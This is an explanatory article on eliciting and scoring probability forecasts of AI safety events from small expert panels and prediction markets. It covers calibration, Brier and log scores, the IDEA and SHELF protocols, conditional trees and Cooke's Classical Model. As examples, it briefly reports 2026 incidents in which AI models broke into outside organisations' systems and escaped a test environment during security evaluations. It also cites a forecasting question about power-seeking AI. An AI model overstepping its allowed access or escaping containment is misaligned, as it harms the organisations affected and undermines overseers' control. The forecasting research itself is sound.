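# Eliciting calibrated probabilities on AI safety events from small expert groups

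## What is a calibrated probability, and when is a group or market too small?

Probability elicitation means asking people to state how likely an event is as a number. Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts do it routinely, and it is most useful where past data are too scarce for a statistical model. In AI safety, developers want such numbers when deciding whether to release a model, regulators when deciding what to inspect, and researchers when deciding what to work on. They ask about AI safety events, which are specified occurrences bearing on harm from AI or loss of control over it, each with a date and a rule for deciding whether it happened. Applying that rule is called settlement. Often only a few people can answer, perhaps a panel of five to thirty experts or a handful of traders betting on the event.

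One such event would be a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) disclosing within the next twelve months that one of its AI agents entered an outside company's computer system without permission. Anthropic made such a disclosure on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reporting that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. If a panel at the start of 2026 had put the probability of such a disclosure that year at 10%, would it have been wrong?

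Nobody can tell from that one answer. Events with a 10% chance do happen, one time in ten, and 2026 may have been the one. A quiet year would not have proved the panel right either. The way to test a 10% is to collect all the events to which the panel gave 10%, wait for settlement and count. If about one in ten happened, and about three in ten of those at 30%, and so on up the scale, the panel is calibrated. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, put it formally: whenever the forecast is p, the event happens in 100 × p per cent of cases. So calibration belongs to a track record, and a "calibrated probability" for a single event is shorthand for a probability from a source with a good record. (For rare events that record has to be very long.)

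### Calibrated and useless

Calibration is not enough, though. Suppose three people answer the same ten questions about AI safety events, and three of the events happen. Ann says 30% every time. Ben says 60% for five of the questions, including the three whose events happen, and 0% for the other five. Carla says 90% where Ben says 60%, and 10% where he says 0%.

Ann is perfectly calibrated because she gave every event a 30% chance and three in ten happened. But her forecasts wouldn't help a security team that has time to prepare for only five of the events decide which five to choose. Ben is also calibrated, since three of the five events he put at 60% happened and none of the five he put at 0% did, and his forecasts show the team which five to prepare for. This ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not is called discrimination. Carla discriminates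 as well as Ben but is overconfident. Anyone who knows her record can correct for that by reading her 90% as 60%, but no such correction would help with Ann's forecasts, because they are all the same.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same point in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* about weather forecasts that repeat the historical average. These forecasts are calibrated by construction, but they often lack sharpness, which means they spread the probability too widely to be informative. I also gave Ann the base rate (the share of events that happen) in advance, which no real forecaster gets. A meteorologist can estimate it from decades of rainfall records, but nobody has comparable records of AI agents breaking into companies, so even a forecast that only repeats the base rate is hard to make in AI safety.

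### Putting a score on it

The usual way to judge calibration and discrimination together is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into three parts: miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the base rate. For the three forecasters the split looks like this:

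| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% ten times | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% five times, 0% five times | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 90% five times, 10% five times | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Carla scores better than Ann despite being overconfident. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, gives a similar example using ten real forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions. On the scale used here, the forecaster scored 0.095, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Brier's own figures are twice as large, 0.19 and 0.42, because he summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain.

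Differences in the uncertainty column can mislead anyone comparing scores across fields. If one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who says 1% every time averages about 0.01, which looks far better than Ben's 0.12 but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, warn that the base rate affects the average score but has nothing to do with the expert's ability, so comparisons make sense only on the same set of events. Because many AI safety events are rare, a low Brier score on a list of them is weak evidence of skill until one knows what the constant forecast would have scored.

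Why square the difference, instead of just taking the distance between forecast and outcome? Because the plain distance rewards lying. Someone who believes the chance is 10%, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. By saying 0% instead she expects only 0.10. With that rule in force, a panel of honest doubters would report that nothing will ever go wrong. Brier was worried about exactly this sort of thing, which he called "playing the system". Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they truly believe. The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. Let q be the forecaster's true belief and p the probability she reports:

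Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² reaches its minimum, zero, only at p = q.

The Brier score is strictly proper because forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The misclassification rate, which counts how often a forecast fell on the wrong side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 1% can expect the same score by reporting 49%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea of proper scoring, in 1956.

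The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The two scores differ sharply for forecasts near zero. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite if the event happens, so if even one of Ben's five "impossible" events had happened, his average would have stayed infinite however well he forecast afterwards. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse, the Korean Space Weather Agency did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score but infinitely worse on the logarithmic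 score.

The choice of score is partly a value judgement. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to give small differences between small probabilities as much weight as the logarithmic score does. That seems fair for rainfall, but I find it less convincing for AI safety events, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand may decide whether an expensive precaution is worth taking. However, a small panel answers few questions, so one surprise can outweigh the rest of its record under the logarithmic score. Forecasting sites differ too. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

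### Asking and trading

So far each forecaster has been a single person. There are two main ways to get one number out of several people.

A direct way to get a probability from a group is to ask its members. In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities, a formula combines them, and each forecaster gets a score once the outcome is known. The simplest formula is the average, which combines forecasts of 40% and 10% into 25%. Expert panels often follow a fixed procedure. In the IDEA protocol, which Hanea and colleagues used for part of their data, experts research the question, give a first estimate anonymously, see and discuss one another's reasons, and then give a second estimate, which goes into the average.

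The indirect way is to let people bet. In a prediction market they trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the standard reading: a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. The logic is that a trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects 40 cents from a contract that costs 30, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 20% sells. In theory most of the traders can be biased and the price still come out right, because better-informed people profit by correcting it. But the theory requires "a sufficient number" of traders, and a small market may not have them. (Some markets use a program that always offers to trade, at prices from a formula, so that a lone trader at least has someone to trade with.)

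### What "small" means

There is no group size below which forecasts become worthless. Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds of forecasters with excellent records beat crowds about three times their size, in both polls and markets. However, the organisers had picked those forecasters from thousands of people who had answered hundreds of questions over several years. Few panels of AI safety experts have been tested and selected in this way, so the result is encouraging about small groups in general but provides little evidence about an untested panel.

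In a small group, each expert has too much influence on the result. Suppose five experts answer 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The average is 14%. Without the fifth expert, it would be 7.5%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that one person's absence had nearly halved the estimate.

Experts tend to make the same mistakes, so adding one to a group improves the average less than adding an independent expert would. If all the experts are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five experts are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, thirty are equivalent to 3.1, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 3.4. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*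 and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". AI safety specialists read the same published evaluations, and many have worked at the same few companies, so I expect their errors to be substantially correlated. Shared errors also limit what one can learn by removing a member and seeing whether the average moves. A large change shows that the panel is too small, but a stable average may mean either that the panel is large enough or that everyone on it shares a mistaken assumption.

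The size of a market depends on how much money is bet as well as how many people trade. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* stood at 21% in April 2026, with seven traders. In May, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which required more than $100 million in damage during 2026, stood at 25%, with 26 traders. Readers can't tell from these percentages alone that the markets were much smaller than a busy election market.

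A third market, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce...*, is thin, meaning it has so few traders, or so little money, that a small trade moves the price a long way. Traders bet on whether any of four leading developers will disclose before 2027 that hackers have stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them has the model). In May 2026 the market had 36 traders and a price of 41%. An automated account that put the chance at 18% had just bet 78 units of play money on "no", which moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, still more than twice the account's estimate. If the market had held plenty of money, other traders would have had good reason to close that gap, or to bet heavily against the account if they thought it was wrong.

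Prices in thin markets also go stale, because the displayed price usually reflects the last trade, however old. If the last trade in a market on AI agents took place on July 20, 2026, the price did not reflect OpenAI's disclosure the next day or Anthropic's the week after. A panel's answer goes stale too, but it is normally dated.

### Why AI safety questions end up here

Prediction markets attract plenty of money overall, but most of it goes to a small share of events. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, analysed about $41 billion of trading on Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, between November 2022 and August 2026. The biggest 1% of its 764,000 events accounted for 64% of the volume. The others averaged roughly $20,000 each, and because the distribution is so skewed, the typical event must have drawn much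 less. Just 1% of accounts did 79% of the trading, so even a large volume may come from a few people.

People bet mostly on topics that interest the public. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) shows sports, cryptocurrency and politics leading Polymarket's volume for most of the period it covers, with science well below. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi, another large platform, and pointed to a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Few people care whether an agent will escape a particular kind of test environment, so a trader who spends a week researching that question can win only what the few people on the other side have staked.

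Paying a panel can overcome the lack of interest but not the lack of specialists. Anthropic's later assessment of the 2026 incidents explained that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. All four incidents known by then happened in exercises from the same outside partner. Forecasting them well would have required knowing both how that partner set up its tests and how the newest models behave when a task turns out to be hard. Very few people know either, and most of them work for the companies involved.

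Even they may lack the evidence. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of some 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch. METR, an outside evaluator, then got access to transcripts and to confidential information from staff under a special agreement. Ordinary panellists and traders have no such access and depend on what companies choose to publish. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports growing concern that companies do not disclose major security incidents.

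Secrecy affects what a forecast means as well as how good it is. The event at the start of this section and the one in the market on stolen weights are both disclosures. A 10% forecast for a disclosure could reflect a 10% chance of a break-in that the company is certain to report, or a 50% chance of a break-in that it has a 20% chance of reporting.

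## How is an AI safety event put to a small panel of experts?

Suppose an organiser asks ten experts how likely "a serious AI incident" is next year. One says 90%, because AI models broke into several companies' systems during security tests in 2026 and she counts those as serious. Another says 5%, because he counts only incidents in which people die. The two may agree completely about what will happen next year. Averaging these two answers gives 47.5%, which doesn't estimate the probability of either kind of incident.

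So before anyone gives a number, the organiser has to write down whose AI counts, how bad the event must be, when it must happen and which source will show that it did. For the break-ins, the question might become:

> Will Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI publicly confirm, by 31 December 2027, that one of its AI models entered another organisation's computer system without permission between 1 January and 30 June 2027?

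Naming four companies excludes every other developer, but the organiser then knows whose announcements to check. Entry counts even if it causes no damage. A panel that cares about damage needs a different question and will probably give it a much lower probability.

The question above has two dates because break-ins can take a long time to surface. Anthropic found one from January 2026 only in August. If an organiser had asked whether an Anthropic model would carry out such a break-in in the first quarter of 2026, and had settled the question in April, the answer would have been "no". The experts who gave the lowest probabilities would have got the best scores even though the break-in had happened. Even the six-month gap between the two dates would miss a June break-in that stayed hidden for seven months, but a longer gap would delay the scores.

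The organiser needs a rule for what counts as "publicly confirm". Anthropic published a report, while the news about Meta and Google also came through the press. CNN ran *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* in August 2026, and The Indian Express ran *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September. Both companies confirmed the break-ins. If only a company's own publications counted, the organiser might have to ignore a confirmation that a journalist obtained.

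New laws further complicate settlement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, which The Paypers published in November 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Reports to officials may not be made public, so the organiser has to decide whether a confidential report counts and how anyone would learn of it. The legal definition of an incident may also be narrower than the one in the question. A forecaster who expects the laws to make more incidents public should give a higher probability for 2027 than for 2026, even if she expects the models to behave the same.

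McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how to turn experts' worries into questions that can be settled. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) for about an hour each. The interviews produced rough prompts, such as "major progress in interpretability by 2030", that didn't define what counts as major. A separate team then drafted several versions of each question and compared them on whether the wording kept what the expert had in mind, whether someone could settle the question, and how much effort a forecaster would need to understand it. The team also looked for false positives, where the question would resolve "yes" although what the expert feared had not happened, and for false negatives.

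One of their finished questions is about an AI that seeks power. The answer is "yes" if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done things like acquiring significant resources, infiltrating key systems or hacking. The $5 million threshold presumably keeps routine shutdowns from counting. But it could also produce a false negative, because the answer would stay "no" if a developer caught such an AI early and switched it off at no cost.

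Even carefully drafted questions can turn out to be ambiguous or impossible to resolve. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous. Another, on turtle strandings, could not be resolved because the methods for collecting and reporting the data changed during the study. AI safety questions are probably more vulnerable to this problem because they mostly depend on companies' disclosures.

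### Splitting a large risk into parts

Some risks are too big or too distant for a panel to judge in one step. McCaslin and colleagues' interviews started with such a risk, that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee gave a probability for it, then named an earlier event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability. They then gave the new probability if that event happened. Repeating this for later dates produces a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the final probability changes as events do or don't happen.

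The interviews led to 75 questions. One of the most informative is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do any of several specific things to a country's people, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. If this happened, eight sceptical superforecasters would multiply their average extinction probability of 0.25% by about 13, and a group of worried experts would roughly double theirs, which started at 16.8%.

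The numbers in a tree have to fit together. Write U for the distant event and c for the earlier one:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U given c) + P(not c) × P(U given not c).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(c) × P(U given c) cannot exceed P(U). A forecaster who would multiply her probability of U by 13 if c happened can therefore give c a probability of at most 1 in 13, or about 8%. People easily break this rule when they answer one question at a time. McCaslin and colleagues built a check for this into their survey and asked forecasters to revise answers that broke the rule.

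They ranked the questions by how much forecasters expected the answers to change their minds about extinction. On this measure, their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Only eight people did the rating, though, and a high rank doesn't show that forecasters can forecast a question well. The method also takes a lot of work. For future use, the researchers suggest turning only one or two ideas from each interview into full questions, which seems about right for an organiser with a small panel.

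A conditional tree shows which near events bear on a distant one. For harms that people cause with AI, such as cyber attacks, there is a more mechanical way to split the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break it into a chain of factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

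The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and each must work. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and an attempt needs three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the previous step worked. Then 10% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and if each success causes $200,000 of harm, the yearly total is $20 million. A security specialist may well have an intuition about how often an intruder who controls one computer reaches the rest of the network, though hardly anyone has one about the $20 million. Splitting the estimate also separates the ways AI could make things worse, since it might draw in new attackers without making any of them more skilful. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a simple model of this general kind to work out what a worrying result in a capability test would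 mean for the risk of a biological attack.

Experts commenting on the cyber team's workshops said that narrower questions were easier to reason about, according to a team member's comment on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The team member left open whether splitting a question more finely still helps once the answers are combined, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Errors multiply, so an expert who is 20% too high on each of ten factors ends up with a product about six times the correct value. Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a step means choosing particular routes through it, which leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for. Two experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined answers describe an attack neither had in mind. The factors also depend on one another. If attacks become more likely to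 succeed, more people will probably attempt them, but the cyber model does not include that link.

### From first guess to final answer

One way to collect the experts' answers is the Delphi method, in which they answer privately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, with no other contact between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it to rank 24 AI risks. The answers are supposed to converge after several rounds. But *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) notes that consensus has no established definition, and researchers have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and then combining the final answers.

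Keeping experts apart stops a senior or talkative member from swaying the others, but it also stops anyone from telling a colleague that he has misread the question. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer privately, hold a discussion, and then answer privately again. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, although the evidence they cite suggests only minor gains beyond 6 to 12. They advise organisers to look for varied backgrounds and specialisms, because publications, experience and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well.

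In the **Investigate** round, which follows an introductory call, the experts have about two weeks to research the questions and answer them individually. They may consult anyone except one another. The organiser should hold back background data until the round is over, because people tend to anchor, or stay too close to a figure they have already seen.

To estimate a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally says how confident she is that the truth lies between the first two. Someone who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and add a little on either side, whereas starting with the extremes makes her think about how things could turn out very differently. Asking for plausible values discourages useless limits, such as 0% and 100% for a probability. The expert chooses her own confidence level because earlier experiments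 had found that people were less overconfident when they did so than when the organiser demanded, say, a 90% range.

Since the experts choose different levels, the organiser rescales the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert is asked how many break-ins the four companies will disclose in 2027, and answers 2 at the lowest, 12 at the highest and 5 as a best guess, with 60% confidence. To turn this into an 80% range, the organiser stretches each side by 80/60:

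Lower end = 5 − (5 − 2) × 80/60 = 1

Upper end = 5 + (12 − 5) × 80/60 ≈ 14.3

An expert who thinks a range of 1 to 14 is too wide can change it in the next round. Over many questions, calibrated 80% ranges contain the true value eight times out of ten.

For questions about the probability of a single event, like the one about the four companies, IDEA drops the confidence step because a confidence level would be a probability about a probability, which most people find hard to understand. The expert gives only a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess.

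**Discuss.** The organiser sends everyone a graph of all the answers, labelled by code name. A facilitator then asks what could make the figure very high or very low, and encourages people to explain their evidence so that the group can share information and clear up misunderstandings. Nobody has to agree, which lowers the risk of groupthink.

One of the Great Barrier Reef questions shows how discussion can correct a large error. It asked for the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on a particular reef. In one group, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less per survey tow, but the remaining answer was so large that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. In the comments from the same exercise, one participant said that 60 had been a mistake and changed it to 0.6.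 In such a small group, no formula based on a simple average could have corrected an error of that size. Hemming and colleagues advise against deleting such answers automatically, since an expert who gives an outlying answer may know something that the others don't.

**Estimate and aggregate.** The experts answer again in private, so that they can change or keep their answers without the others watching. The organiser then averages the second-round answers and reports the individual ones alongside. In the Great Barrier Reef study, the whole process ran by email from 1 March to 4 April 2016. Of the 101 people who signed up, 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. A panel of ten that lost members between rounds at the same rate would finish with seven or eight.

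SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also begins with private judgements, but the whole group then settles on a single answer. The experts meet, usually in one room, and a trained facilitator helps them agree on a probability distribution (a curve showing how likely each possible value is). If they can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would sum up the group's views. If five experts on a panel expect about two disclosed break-ins next year and five expect about twenty, IDEA would average their best guesses to eleven, which nobody believes, although the individual answers would show the split. In SHELF, the group might settle on a curve with one hump near two and another near twenty, which better describes what the panel knows. However, the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and a persuasive expert can sway the others more easily than in IDEA,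 which is a concern if some of the panel work for the companies in question.

### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot for the most detailed attempt to use IDEA for an AI risk. The pilot covered one step of a cyber attack, in which a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware. It linked this step to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that researchers use to test AI models. For each of five exercises, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model for which that exercise was the hardest it could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five exercises.

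The organisers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. The online workshop lasted two hours. Each exercise took 15 minutes: seven and a half for reading and a first answer, five for discussion, and two and a half for a final answer. The organisers told everyone that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts estimated it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve every task in Cybench.

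The experts disagreed widely, which these figures don't show, and the study had to discard two experts' answers because they had misread the question. Discussion is meant to catch such misreadings, so five minutes was evidently too short. The experts needed some starting point, here 25%, because the study was about how much AI adds, but a group that has just seen "25%" may answer 30% partly for that reason.

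Later in the year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gave a panel far more time and work. They built models of nine different attacks but put only one to human experts, and used language models playing experts to estimate the rest. In that one, a moderately skilled gang breaks into a small company through internet-exposed software, steals its data, encrypts the company's copy and demands a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They call this a convenience sample, meaning whoever was available and willing, so it may not represent the field.

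The ransomware model had ten factors, and the experts had to judge each at five levels of AI ability, which makes about 50 estimates. For each estimate they went through the four steps and wrote down their reasons, giving about 200 numbers per expert. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and repeated the estimates. Some factors were probabilities, but these were success rates over many attacks, so asking for a confidence level made more sense than it would for a single event. To lighten the load, the experts were not asked about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, the study describes a commitment of weeks or months, and the methodology paper estimates up to a month of part-time work per model. At that rate, the same experts would have needed up to nine months for all nine models.

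The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of gangs has no upper limit. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability.

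Disagreement about quantities has a large effect on the total. The study combined the experts' answers by simulation. Each of many runs picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values together. Suppose that eight experts' answers each imply yearly harm of $1 million and a ninth's imply $100 million. The average is then $12 million, twelve times the figure implied by each of the other eight. The study's average risk was similarly higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values.

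Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect of people who know that their colleagues disagree with them. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 across the nine experts, but ranged from 0.08 for one to 0.8 for another. They take this as a sign that some experts adjust their uncertainty sensibly while others may be over- or underconfident. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because a confident outlier is sometimes right. They do not claim that the experts were calibrated, and they note that the test does not measure calibration against the truth, since all nine could be far from it. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against reading them as forecasts or using the exact numbers for decisions.

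The methodology paper describes a different kind of check. Before sending one expert twelve probabilities to review, the team falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, about which there is at least some evidence. It shows little about how well anyone can judge the effect of an AI that does not exist yet.

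Almost none of the 50 estimates can be checked against what happens. Each is conditional on criminals having a model that can solve exercises up to a certain level and no further, and nobody will ever be able to count attacks under that condition. Real models improve every few months while defenders adapt, so a rise in attacks could have many causes. Murray and colleagues hope to address this by publishing predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI help. They also mention that one of their ransomware risk models implies a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws. They say security firms should be able to detect a rise of that size. An organiser could turn this prediction into a panel question with a threshold, a date and a named data source, and score the answers.

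## How accurate have small expert panels been where the answers became known?

Organisers usually ask experts about things that nobody can measure, so they rarely find out whether the answers were right. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way around this, the Classical Model. Experts also answer seed questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. Each expert's answers to the main questions are then weighted by how well she did on the seed questions.

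Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018) reports that the quantities the organisers wanted to know were later observed in only two of 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of 33 later studies. Most of the evidence on small panels therefore comes from seed questions.

### Ten seed questions and two experts

Suppose Dora and Emil sit on a panel about AI agents, and the organiser has ten unpublished test results. One seed question asks what percentage of a new set of hacking exercises a certain model solved. Each expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. Dora answers 30%, 50% and 70%, meaning she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 30%, a 50% chance that it is below 50% and a 95% chance that it is below 70%.

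Her three numbers divide the scale into four parts. If her probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest part, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Here is how the two experts did on all ten seeds:

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
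| Dora | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Emil | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Emil is overconfident. He was 90% sure of each range, but six of the ten true values fell outside.

The last column measures how well the counts fit the expected ones. If s is the share of true values in each part, p the expected share and M the number of seeds, the organiser adds up over the four parts:

D = 2M × sum of s × ln(s/p).

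D is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. It is 0.89 for Dora and 15.0 for Emil. The statistical-accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose probabilities were all correct would get a D at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for comparing observed counts with expected ones. Dora's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half a true value to fall into some of the parts.

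Small differences in this score mean little. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) imagine an expert who gives the same ranges as someone with Dora's score but gets four medians exactly right. His score drops to 0.39 because the formula counts an exact hit as falling below the median. The score is also lenient. An expert whose ranges miss four of ten true values, two on each side, can still get 0.10, although a calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 80 times. The chi-square curve is a poor approximation with so few seeds. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) accepts that ten seeds reveal only gross differences between experts, but argues that experts on a panel usually do differ that much.

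An expert could also do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true values fell inside, five on each side of the median, she would score 0.55. So the model adds an information score, which measures how far the expert's probabilities depart from an even spread over the whole scale. For Dora's answer of 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100:

Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) ≈ 0.55.

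Each term compares the probability Dora gives to one part with that part's share of the scale. If Emil answers 40, 50 and 60, he scores 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score. The organiser averages each person's scores over all the seeds. Suppose the averages are also 0.55 and 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is about 0.46 for Dora and 0.002 for Emil, so she gets 99.5% of the weight and he gets 0.5%. Emil could not match her weight by giving narrower ranges, because he would need an information score of about 250, and the highest among the 322 real experts that Hanea and Nane plot was 3.81. The model also gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The cut-off makes the weighting a proper scoring rule in the long run. The organiser then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

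The organiser can set the cut-off at a conventional level such as 0.05, or try every possible level and keep the one that gives the best combined forecast on the seed questions. The second method often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke says that the others are not "rejected", since the remaining experts' answers already capture their views, but an organiser may find that hard to explain to the experts who get no weight.

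Cooke objects to the Brier score because adding up scores for single questions can hide poor calibration. Someone who says 50% for each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total whether heads comes up 50 times or 100 times. However, splitting the Brier score into its parts reveals the difference. The average score per toss is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all uncertainty with 50 heads and all miscalibration with 100.

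### Most experts fail, most panels pass

The 33 later studies ran from 2006 to March 2015, for clients such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Commission. The panels had 4 to 21 members, and most used ten seeds. Only 87 of the 322 experts (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005 and about a third below 0.0001, so a score like Emil's would have been common. Since very wide ranges hardly lower the score, these experts' ranges must mostly have been too narrow or too far to one side.

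*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts had statistical accuracy scores below 0.05.

Experts on the same panel can score very differently. In a study of the North American Great Lakes, nine specialists estimated what invasive species that arrived by ship had cost the region. They also answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The best expert scored 0.45 and the worst about two billionths. The model gave all the weight to two of the nine experts.

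Panels did far better than their members. When Colson and Cooke gave all experts equal weight, the combined forecast scored above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies and 0.04 in the other. Overconfident experts often put their narrow ranges in different places, so an average of their distributions covers all of those ranges. Averaging doesn't help if the experts all make the same mistake. In a panel of five listed under "Spain" in Cooke's newer table of 58 studies, the equal-weight forecast scored about 0.00001 and the weighted forecast scored hardly better.

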